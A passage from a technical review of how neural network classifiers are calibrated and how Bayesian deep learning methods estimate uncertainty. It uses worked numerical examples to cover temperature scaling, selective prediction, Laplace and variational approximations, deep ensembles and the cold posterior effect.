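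The way ECE is computed can reverse a conclusion about calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found an almost linear relation between ECE and classification error across image models whose confidence had been corrected. The number of bins determined whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that a correction tuned on one variant of the measure looks best when scored with the same variant. An operator who compares ECE before and after an update should at least use the same bins and number of predictions both times.

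### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose it rains in a town on 30 out of 100 days. A forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. An informed forecaster picks out 40 days when rain is likely, and it rains on 24 of those and on 6 of the other 60. The overconfident forecaster in the table picks out the same 40 days but gives probabilities that are too extreme.

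| Forecaster | Probability of rain | Average gap from the observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.3 on every day | 0 | 0.210 |
| Informed | 0.6 on 40 days, 0.1 on 60 days | 0 | 0.150 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 on 40 days, 0.1 on 60 days | 0.12 | 0.186 |

The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of rain and $y$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The overconfident forecaster has the worst calibration but still beats the base rate. To see why, group the days by the probability given. Let $n_g$ be the number of days in group $g$, $p_g$ their probability, $r_g$ the share of them with rain, and $r$ the share of all days with rain. The score then splits exactly into three terms:

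$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(p_g-r_g)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(r_g-r)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The uncertainty term is $0.3\times 0.7 = 0.21$ for every forecaster, because it depends only on the weather. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. It is zero for the base rate and 0.06 for the other two. Exaggeration adds $0.4\times(0.9-0.6)^2 = 0.036$ to the overconfident forecaster's calibration error, which is less than the 0.06 gained from resolution. Berta and colleagues use two terms, calibration error and refinement error, where refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution.

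Sharpness is how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1, regardless of the outcomes. The overconfident forecaster is sharper than the informed one but does worse, so sharpness is useful only if the forecasts stay calibrated.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by giving a probability other than the one they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance of rain is $q$ but announces $p$. The Brier score they should expect is

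$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when $p=q$. The absolute error $|p-y|$ seems similar but doesn't have this property. With $q=0.6$, honestly announcing 0.6 has an expected error of 0.48, while announcing certain rain has an expected error of 0.40. A forecaster paid by that rule would therefore learn to exaggerate, as would a network trained on it.

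The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is the loss $L$ that ordinary training minimises. It is also proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. It penalises confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. An event given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the log score when it happens, and an event given zero adds infinity, while the Brier score for a single yes-or-no forecast never exceeds 1. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score for this reason.

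### Overconfident networks and why training produced them

Guo and colleagues found that trained networks were often poorly calibrated, even though minimising a proper score during training should arguably calibrate them. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network with a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a much more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Most of the networks they tested, on text as well as images, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

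They suggest that the cause is the training set. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them. It carries that confidence over to new images, some of which it misclassifies. In one of their training runs, the log score on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem.

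This may be only part of the explanation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on simpler models in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of weights grows.

### Temperature scaling, step by step

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training with a single number. The developers freeze the weights and run the network on labelled examples that it has not seen. They divide every score by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

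$$p_k = \frac{\exp(f_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j/T)}$$

They choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average log score on those examples and use it for every later prediction. If the class scores are 2, 1 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51, while lowering it to 0.5 raises the top probability to 0.87. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

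Finding $T$ is easy because the loss, as a function of $1/T$, has a single minimum. Mattei and Loureiro show that at this minimum, the average loss on the real labels equals the loss expected under the network's own probabilities. If the real loss is higher, the network is overconfident and $T$ should rise.

Temperature scaling fails if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples. The best temperature is then zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty. This is a danger with small samples. For example, a network that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 50 examples all correct. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T\ge 1$, so that scaling can never raise confidence. That is sensible for an overconfident network, but it would prevent scaling from correcting an underconfident one.

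For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which lets every corrected score depend on all the original ones, raised the ECE to 25.49%. With 100 classes, matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 numbers using only 5,000 held-out images. Guo and colleagues concluded that simple corrections work best.

Berta and colleagues tested that conclusion on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, comparing the Brier score before and after each correction. A correction applied to a model's outputs cannot reduce refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and any loss of resolution worsens the score. A version of matrix scaling with penalties on its many parameters ranked first on average on problems with several classes, well ahead of temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues' matrix scaling seems to have failed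 because it lacked such penalties. Methods that replace each probability with the observed frequency in its bin did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. On one large collection of yes-or-no problems with tabular data, no method consistently improved on the original probabilities.

### Newer classifiers are often underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image networks with three older ones on ImageNet. The recent ones were more accurate but tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt, for instance, was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was probably around 77%. An older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the two ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

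Underconfidence helped calibration under distribution shift. Corrupted images lower accuracy more than they lower confidence, which moves an underconfident network towards calibration but makes an overconfident one less calibrated. Fitting a temperature to an underconfident network on clean images raises its confidence, so it can become overconfident when corruption lowers its accuracy. This is probably why temperature scaling increased the ECE of EVA, another recent network, by 0.034 under the most severe corruptions.

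The pattern may not hold outside large web collections. When Hekler and colleagues retrained several of these designs on skin images, corruption raised the calibration error of all of them, old and new. They suspect that the behaviour on ImageNet comes from training on huge numbers of similar pictures. Yet *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) found underconfidence in all three networks it trained on images of cervical cells. The fitted temperature for two of them was about 0.25, the lowest value the search allowed. Developers can no longer assume they know whether a new classifier will be overconfident or underconfident.

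A temperature, like the certified radius in randomised smoothing, is specific to one set of weights. After an update, the old temperature may be too high or too low, and refitting it requires new labels, which test-time adaptation doesn't have. Test-time adaptation can also make a network more confident without making it more accurate.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, the system answers if its confidence is at least some threshold $\tau$ and otherwise passes the case to a person. Raising $\tau$ lowers the share of inputs it answers and, if confidence is informative, the error rate among those answers. Researchers call this error rate the risk and the share answered the coverage, and they plot one against the other as a risk–coverage curve. (For prediction sets, coverage means something else: how often the set contains the true answer.)

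The original 200 predictions, of which 80 out of 100 at 0.9 and 60 out of 100 at 0.6 were right, give a curve with only two useful points. The system can answer everything with a risk of 30%, or only the predictions at 0.9 with a risk of 20%. A perfect ranking would put all 140 correct answers ahead of the 60 wrong ones. In general, a classifier with accuracy $a$ that answers a share $c$ of its inputs cannot have a risk below

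$$\text{risk}_{\min}(c) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{a}{c}\right)$$

With $a=0.7$, this is zero up to an answered share of 70% and 12.5% at 80%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies the gap between real systems and this ideal. Some of this gap is unavoidable because no ranking can predict errors caused by pure noise in the labels.

Better calibration does not necessarily narrow the gap. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 in the example reduces the ECE from 0.05 to zero, but the two points on the curve stay where they were. Changing every confidence to 0.7 also gives an ECE of zero, but the answers can then no longer be ranked by confidence. If a network gave 0.52 to every correct answer and 0.51 to every wrong one, a threshold between the two values would remove every mistake, even though the network would be badly calibrated.

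Temperature scaling can alter the ranking slightly when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At $T=0.5$ their top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, which reverses the order, because the first image's top two classes are nearly tied. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the ECE of all three networks but left the gap to the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, since the average can change which images look doubtful. Heavier corruption of the test images widened the gap, so declining to answer became less effective as errors became more common.

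Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. If a network is calibrated, an operator who sets $\tau=0.9$ knows that at most about 10% of the answers will be wrong. The ranking determines how many inputs the system can answer at that risk.

### Calibrated on average, in groups and over time

All the definitions so far average over everyone who receives the same confidence. Suppose a diagnostic model's predictions at 0.8 confidence are split evenly between adults and children, and are right 90% of the time for adults and 70% for children. The model is calibrated overall at that confidence, but its confidence is off by 0.10 for each group. If the hospital then admits more children, so that they make up 80% of the patients who receive 0.8 confidence, accuracy at that confidence falls to 74%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged. A model calibrated within each group would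 have stayed calibrated after this shift.

Multicalibration requires calibration across many such groups at once. Rabanser and Papernot describe a practical test, based on a result by Gollakota and colleagues, that trains a second model to predict whether the first will be right on each input. If the second model predicts this better than the first model's confidence does, its predictions reveal groups in which that confidence is wrong.

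Good calibration across a group of predictions does not show that each individual probability is accurate. A probability of 0.6 for one photograph is hard to check against a single label, because the predicted class either matches the label or doesn't. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) uses datasets in which many people labelled the same item, so the share who chose each class can serve as the target, but few deployed systems have such labels.

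Calibration errors can also cancel out over time. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions a month, all at a confidence of 0.7. In each month from January to June 90% of them are right, and in each month from July to December 50% are. Over the year 70% are right, so the ECE for the year is zero, even though confidence and accuracy differ by 0.20 in every month. Similarly, the coverage of prediction sets can match its target over a year but miss it in every month.

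The model's annual figures would be informative only when compared with another model's. Its Brier score for predicting whether its answers are right is 0.21 over the year, while a model that reported 0.9 confidence in the first half and 0.5 in the second would get a better score of 0.17. But achieving that score requires knowing when the change occurs.

An operator might refit the confidence each month using the previous month's labels. If the same cycle repeats, the refitted confidence would be right in ten months of the year and wrong by 0.40 in January and July. If accuracy instead alternated between 90% and 50% from one month to the next, the refitted confidence would be wrong by 0.40 every month, twice the error of leaving it unchanged. Checking more often would catch changes sooner, but each sample would be smaller. With 1,000 predictions at 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model shows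 a gap of about 0.01 between confidence and accuracy by chance. With 30 predictions the gap is about 0.07, enough to trigger corrections for changes that never happened.

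## How a neural network can hold a distribution over its weights

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence after training, whereas Bayesian deep learning tries to derive it from uncertainty about the weights. Many settings of the weights usually fit the training data about equally well, and their average prediction on a new input is less confident when they disagree.

### The posterior and the predictive integral

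For a training set $D$ with $N$ labelled examples, Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the weights:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(\theta)\,\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\,d\theta$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ is usually a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance, $1/\alpha$, for every weight. Its negative logarithm is $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ plus a constant. Finding the peak of the posterior, $\theta^*$, is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

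Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, insists that stopping at this peak is not Bayesian, even though it involves a prior and Bayes' rule, because it stakes everything on one setting of the weights. A Bayesian prediction averages over all of them:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Suppose three equally plausible settings of a network's weights give a skin photograph melanoma probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97, which average 0.94. For a photograph from an unfamiliar camera, they give 0.95, 0.20 and 0.35, which average 0.50. The first setting alone would give 0.95 for both photographs.

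Neither integral has an exact solution for a neural network, because the weights affect the output through many nonlinear layers. Adding up the values on a grid is hopeless too. ResNet-50, a common image network, has about 25 million weights, so ten trial values for each would make $10^{25{,}000{,}000}$ combinations. Researchers therefore approximate twice. They replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, then draw $M$ settings from it and average the resulting probabilities:

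$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\theta_m),\qquad \theta_m\sim q(\theta)$$

Each sample takes one full pass through the network. If the predicted probability for a given image varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging ten samples still leaves a standard error of about 0.06.

The training problem also has many good solutions, each in its own basin. Some are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. A method can ignore these duplicates without affecting its predictions. Other basins contain functions that make different predictions on new inputs, and a method that explores only one basin will miss them.

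### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. At the peak $\theta^*$ the slope of the log posterior is zero, so a second-order expansion around it contains only the curvature:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D)\approx\log p(\theta^*\mid D)-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. The exponential of this expression is a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, which is wide in directions where the fit hardly changes. For the coin that gave 7 heads in 10 flips, the approximation has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.145, fairly close to the exact values of 0.67 and 0.13.

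Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue for Bayesian deep learning in *Position* and estimate that fitting the distribution takes a few extra passes over the training data. Memory is the harder problem, because the covariance matrix for 25 million weights has 625 trillion entries and takes up about 2.5 million gigabytes.

Last-layer Laplace keeps a distribution only over the final layer and treats the rest of the network as fixed. With 512 features and ten classes, that layer has 5,130 weights, and their covariance takes about 105 megabytes. For ResNet-50 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the covariance would still take about 17,000 gigabytes. Developers can reduce this to about 21 megabytes by building the covariance from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. The method fails if the fixed layers turn an unfamiliar image into familiar-looking features,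 because every plausible final layer will give much the same answer.

### Why Laplace sampling underfits

Weights drawn from a Laplace Gaussian often fit the training data much worse than the trained network does. A network with two weights, $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, shows why. Suppose there is one training example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, with a noise standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight. Any two weights whose product is 1 fit perfectly, so the good solutions lie on a curve through (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25). Training ends close to (1, 1) because the prior favours small weights.

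In practice, developers replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, since $H$ can have negative curvature in some directions and would then give a negative variance. With Gaussian noise the replacement is

$$G=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^\top J+\alpha I$$

where $J$ contains the derivative of every training output with respect to every weight. Here $J$ is about (1, 1). The curvature is 201 in the direction (1, 1), which changes the product, and 1 in the direction (1, −1), where only the prior contributes. The Gaussian therefore has a standard deviation of 0.07 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

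But the good solutions lie on a curve, and the Gaussian spreads along a straight line that leaves it. A step of length $t$ in the direction (1, −1) changes the product to $1-t^2/2$. Since $t^2$ averages 1, the average prediction at the training input is about 0.5, while the trained network correctly gives 1.

The result also depends on which of several equivalent networks training finds. Weights of 2 and 0.5 compute the same function as weights of 1 and 1, but a Laplace Gaussian centred on 2 and 0.5 gives an average prediction of 0.77. Papamarkou and colleagues consider this dependence arguably the most fundamental flaw of Laplace and similar approximations.

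### Repair by linearisation

The Gauss–Newton matrix is the curvature one would get if the network's output were a linear function of its weights. Linearised Laplace uses the same linear function to predict:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta^*)+J(x)\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

In the two-weight network, a step in the direction (1, −1) no longer changes the output. The average prediction at the training input returns to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At $x=10$, far from the data, the standard deviation grows to 1.

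Calculating the posterior exactly takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of either the number of weights or the number of training examples multiplied by the number of outputs. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) avoids this calculation by turning sampling into an optimisation problem. The method draws random weights from the prior, adds random noise to the training targets, and fits the linear model with a penalty for moving away from the drawn weights. If the noise in the model is Gaussian and the fit converges, the result is an exact posterior sample, but each sample needs its own optimisation run.

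Antorán Cabiscol applied the approach to ResNet-50 with 1.2 million ImageNet images, apparently the first time anyone had done so at this scale without assuming that some of the weights were independent. The thesis also finds that common training practices conflict with the theory when developers use the Laplace approximation to choose the prior variance. For example, the theory assumes that the trained weights are at the peak, where the slope is zero, but a network whose training stopped early has not reached it.

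### Repair by keeping the training predictions fixed

A different repair allows random changes only in weight directions that leave the training predictions as they are. In the linearised network these are the directions $v$ with $Jv=0$, which mathematicians call the kernel of $J$. The kernel-projected posterior is a Gaussian around $\theta^*$ with covariance

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(I-J^{+}J\right)$$

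where $J^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. The matrix in brackets removes from any vector the part that would alter a training prediction. The posterior thus keeps the full prior variance inside the kernel and has none outside it.

In the linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with a single training input, (1, 0), and a prior variance of 1, only $w_1$ affects the training prediction, so $w_1$ stays fixed and $w_2$ varies. The standard deviation of the prediction is 0 at the training input, 0.5 at (1, 0.5) and 3 at (1, 3).

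A program can sample from this posterior without storing $J$ or $\Sigma$. It draws a random vector and works through the training data in batches, each time removing the part of the vector that would change that batch's predictions. A correction for one batch can undo part of an earlier one, so the program repeats the cycle until the vector converges. This method needs memory for only a few vectors the size of the weight vector, but it requires many passes over the data.

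The method ignores the remaining uncertainty caused by noisy labels. In the two-weight network, the standard deviation of 0.1 at the training input would become zero. That network's kernel is also the direction (1, −1), which caused the underfitting. A long step in that direction still ruins the fit of the original network, so one has to predict with the linearised network or take many short steps and recompute the kernel after each.

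The kernel may also be too small to be useful. ResNet-50 has 25 million weights, but it produces 1,000 outputs for each of 1.2 million training images, or 1.2 billion in total. Perhaps no interesting direction in weight space preserves all of them. Preserving only the loss on each image would reduce the number of constraints to 1.2 million.

### Learning the spread during training

Variational inference fits $q$ directly. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, independent of the others. Statisticians measure the distance from $q$ to the posterior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which appears in an exact identity:

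$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid\theta)]-\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the lower bound reduces the distance to the posterior. A program can't compute that distance, but it can estimate the bound from samples. The first term favours a narrow $q$ around weights that fit the data, and the second favours a $q$ as wide as the prior.

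For the two-weight network, a mean-field solution gives each weight a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average prediction at the training input is 0.98, much better than the 0.5 from Laplace, which spreads too far in a straight line. But independent Gaussians cannot represent the fact that $w_1$ could well be 2 if $w_2$ is 0.5, so the mean-field approximation covers only a small part of the curve.

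With IVON, an optimiser from 2024, this kind of training takes about the same computing resources as ordinary training. At each step, IVON draws weights $\theta$ from $q$, computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, and adjusts the means $\mu$. It also estimates the curvature for each weight by averaging $g(\theta-\mu)/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the weight's variance. If the loss is $\frac12h(\theta-\mu)^2$, the gradient is $h(\theta-\mu)$ and this average is exactly $h$. Weights with high curvature then get a small variance. IVON stores the curvature in place of the average of squared gradients that Adam, the usual optimiser, stores for each weight.

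*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade et al., 2026) cites evidence that IVON is as accurate as a standard optimiser and gives better uncertainty estimates than dropout or SWAG, two older and simpler methods. Thomas Möllenhoff, a co-author of the paper, helped develop IVON.

### Dropout and SWAG

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share $p$ of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on during prediction, runs the network several times and averages the results. The method stores a single set of weights and adds no computation to training if the network already uses dropout.

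The weakness is that the developer's choice of $p$ largely determines the spread. If a final unit adds up inputs $h_i$ with weights $w_i$, and dropout rescales the inputs that remain so that their average stays the same, the variance of the sum is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2h_i^2$$

This formula does not include the amount of training data. Ten times as much data would narrow the coin's posterior considerably, but it would leave the dropout variance unchanged if the weights stayed the same. A developer would have to lower $p$ to correct for this.

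SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) continues ordinary training for a while with a fairly high learning rate. As the weights change, it stores their average, their variances and recent deviations from the average, often 20 of them. From these it builds a Gaussian that includes some correlations between weights. To predict, the program draws several sets of weights from the Gaussian and averages their predictions. The weights' movement during training depends on the optimiser's step size and batch size as well as the shape of the posterior, so the Gaussian's spread can be wrong even near the solution.

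### Sampling by adding noise to training

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics turns training itself into a sampler. At each step, the program moves the weights uphill on the log posterior and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\widehat{\nabla}\log p(\theta_t\mid D)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The hat marks a gradient computed on a batch of examples and scaled up to the size of the full dataset. The noise keeps the weights from settling at a peak, and if the steps are small enough, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The program saves a copy of the weights now and then and averages the predictions of those copies.

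Small steps are accurate but slow. For one weight with a Gaussian posterior of variance $v$ and an exact gradient, the samples have variance $v/(1-\epsilon/4v)$, so a step size of $\epsilon=v$ makes the variance 33% too large. Batch gradients add further noise. Successive samples resemble each other, and the weights may never leave the basin where they started. Cyclical schedules are meant to help the weights move between basins by raising the step size to escape one and then lowering it to sample the next.

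### Whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian

A deep ensemble stores several complete networks, trained separately from different random starts, and averages their probabilities. Its developers introduced it as an alternative to Bayesian methods, but Wilson argues that it approximates the Bayesian average. The other methods described so far mostly explore a single basin, while an ensemble places one point in each of several. Two weight settings from the same basin often make nearly the same predictions, so the second adds little to the average. Wilson concludes that a few well-placed points can approximate the Bayesian average better than a detailed description of one basin.

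A deep ensemble is not a posterior, as the coin example shows. If five people fit the chance of heads to 7 heads in ten flips, all five get 0.7, so their ensemble has no spread, although the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.13. A deep ensemble has spread only because the training problem has many solutions and the random starts lead to different ones. It also gives each network equal weight, even if one network's basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and another's holds 1%.

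Wilson's defence is that an accurate predictive distribution does not require samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation to it. That seems fair as a practical argument, but nothing guarantees that an ensemble's spread reflects the evidence, so one can judge the ensemble only by its predictions. Some researchers have tried to bring ensembles closer to Bayesian inference. Papamarkou and colleagues cite theoretical links between the two, and "repulsive" ensembles, which add a force during training that pushes the members apart.

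Bayesian averaging also differs from ensembling when no single setting of the weights is right. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a chance of heads of 0.2 or 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, so the odds favour one of the two wrong values by about a million to one. An equal average of the two would have given the correct value of 0.5. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis is true and that enough data will identify it. Wilson says that deep ensembles also collapse to a single hypothesis as data accumulate, though this should happen only if the separate training runs end up with the same function.

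The table compares the resources that the main methods need for ResNet-50, assuming four bytes per stored number. "Samples" is the number of weight settings the operator chooses to average.

| Method | Stored for prediction | Memory | Training | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | One set of weights | 0.1 GB | One run | 1 |
| Mean-field (IVON) | Means and variances | 0.2 GB | About one run | One per sample |
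| Monte Carlo dropout | One set of weights | 0.1 GB | One run | One per sample |
| SWAG, 20 deviations | Average, variances, deviations | 2.2 GB | One run and some extra | One per sample |
| Langevin, 10 copies | Ten sets of weights | 1 GB | Longer than one run | 10 |
| Ensemble of 5 | Five sets of weights | 0.5 GB | Five runs | 5 |

According to Papamarkou and colleagues, it is still unclear whether any scalable Bayesian method can beat deep ensembles. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate method related to Langevin sampling, often beats them but needs much more computation.

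### Averaging without sampling

Drawing samples multiplies the cost of every prediction, which is a serious problem for a system that has to answer quickly. Wieczorek and colleagues replace the repeated passes with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance for every number inside the network. For a weight with mean $\mu_w$ and variance $s_w^2$, and an independent input with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $s_x^2$, the product has mean $\mu_w\mu_x$ and variance

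$$(s_w^2+\mu_w^2)\,s_x^2+s_w^2\,\mu_x^2$$

A weight of 2 with variance 0.25 and an input of 3 with variance 0.5 therefore give an output of 6 with variance 4.375.

Nonlinear units, such as the function $\max(0,x)$ used in many networks, are harder. An earlier method approximated such functions by a straight line at the mean, so it gave an output of exactly zero for an input with mean −1 and variance 1, although this input is positive 16% of the time and the average output is 0.08. The new method, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), uses the exact mean and variance for such units and a better approximation for normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network. It still assumes that the numbers within a layer vary independently. To correct accumulated errors, it rescales the variance at several layers by factors fitted on labelled examples.

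The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and for BEiT-3, a model of images and text, on NLVR2, a test of judging whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. All the networks were trained with IVON. The first row for each uses only the mean weights, and times are relative to one sample. The last column gives the share of inputs that the system can answer with an error rate of at most 0.5%.

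| Network and method | Time | Accuracy | ECE | Answered at 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, mean weights | 1.0× | 77.2% | 3.48% | 7.1% |
| With temperature scaling | 1.0× | 77.2% | 1.34% | 10.2% |
| Average of four samples | 4.0× | 76.9% | 1.60% | 10.3% |
| CVP | 2.9× | 77.5% | 1.40% | 10.8% |
| BEiT-3, mean weights | 0.9× | 83.4% | 5.92% | 8.5% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.9× | 83.4% | 1.21% | 8.5% |
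| Average of four samples | 4.0× | 83.1% | 3.93% | 14.0% |
| CVP | 2.5× | 83.8% | 1.27% | 14.6% |

If calibration is the only goal, temperature scaling does as well here with less than half the computation. The distribution over weights is more useful for ranking answers. On NLVR2, CVP increased the share of inputs that the system could answer at low risk from 8.5% to 14.6%, although the standard errors are almost 3 percentage points. The gain was clearer with an older model, ViLT, on a set of questions about images, where the share rose from 2.4% to 10.8%. On ImageNet, however, CVP barely improved on temperature scaling.

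Much of CVP's calibration also comes from the factors fitted to the labelled examples. Without these factors, its average ECE over six benchmarks was 4.06%, compared with 2.19% with them. An adaptive system would probably have to refit the factors after an update, as it would a temperature. CVP also roughly doubles the memory needed for a prediction, and Wieczorek and colleagues did not test it on models that generate text.

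### The case for averaging, and the trouble with priors

Wilson's main argument is that neural networks need Bayesian averaging more than most models do. When data determine the parameters tightly, the posterior is a narrow spike and averaging changes almost nothing. But a network has so many weights that the data leave most of them undetermined, and researchers have found large valleys of low training loss in which different weight settings make different predictions on test data. Ordinary training uses only one of these settings, which Wilson considers a key reason for overconfidence and which he thinks also lowers accuracy.

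Papamarkou and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers that includes Wilson and Li, add that Bayesian methods can use expert knowledge, work with small datasets and update beliefs as conditions change. They also point out that conformal prediction, a rival method that produces sets of possible answers, normally assumes that the order of the data does not matter, while a Bayesian model can represent how data depend on time or place. But the Bayesian model also relies on an assumption, that its developers have described this dependence correctly.

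The oldest objection is that nobody has a real prior belief about 25 million weights. Antorán Cabiscol, who favours Bayesian methods, agrees that the weights have no meaning on which to base an informative prior. Developers choose a Gaussian because it is convenient. Wilson replies that the prior that matters is the one over functions. A vague prior over the weights of an image network still favours functions suited to images, because the network's design limits the functions its weights can represent. Any method relies on assumptions of this kind, including the assumption that uncertainty can be ignored.

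Wilson's reply explains why averaging can work with a vague prior, but not how large the uncertainty should be. In the linear model with training input (1, 0), the data do not constrain $w_2$. The prediction at (1, 3) has a standard deviation of 3 if the prior standard deviation is 1, and 30 if it is 10. Both models fit the training data equally well. The prior has the most influence far from the data, where an operator most needs the uncertainty to be right.

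The other common objection is that Bayesian methods take too much computation. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, agree that these methods often need a lot more computation, as well as better approximations. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that developers might sensibly use the same resources for a more accurate ordinary network instead. IVON and methods that need only one pass weaken this objection, but they use independent Gaussians for the weights, which are among the crudest approximations.

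### When a sharpened posterior predicts better

The cold posterior effect is a more awkward problem, because it concerns the theory itself. Researchers found that Bayesian networks often predicted better if they raised the posterior to a power greater than one:

$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T},\qquad T<1$$

This concentrates the distribution around its peaks. The temperature $T$ acts on the distribution over weights, while the one in temperature scaling acts on the scores. For the coin with a uniform prior, $T=0.1$ has the same effect as counting every flip ten times. Ten flips with 7 heads become 100 flips with 70 heads, and the standard deviation falls from 0.13 to 0.045. If the prior and the likelihood were right, exaggerating the evidence like this should not improve the average prediction.

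One possible explanation is poor approximation of the posterior. In the two-weight network, $T=0.1$ reduces the variance in the direction (1, −1) from 1 to 0.1, and the average Laplace prediction at the training input rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Sharpening helps because it keeps the samples closer to the curve of good solutions. This explanation would mean that the true posterior isn't the problem, but it can't account for any effect that remains when the sampling is accurate.

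Another candidate is the prior. If a standard Gaussian over the weights favours unsuitable functions, more weight on the data helps to overrule it.

A third explanation is the way people build datasets. Suppose a collection includes an image only if three annotators independently choose the same label. If each annotator chooses class $k$ with probability $p_k$, all three choose it with probability $p_k^3$. The correct likelihood for that image is the cube of the usual one, so it is correct to count its label three times. Papamarkou and colleagues cite related work that attributes some successes of learning from partly labelled data to the same kind of curation.

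They also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who blame a likelihood that assumes too much noise in the labels. The labels of a clean image collection are almost always correct, but a Bayesian network with the usual softmax likelihood may remain quite uncertain even about its training images. Counting each label several times reduces that uncertainty. Data augmentation, which trains the network on cropped or mirrored copies of each image, complicates this further because the copies are neither one observation nor several independent ones.

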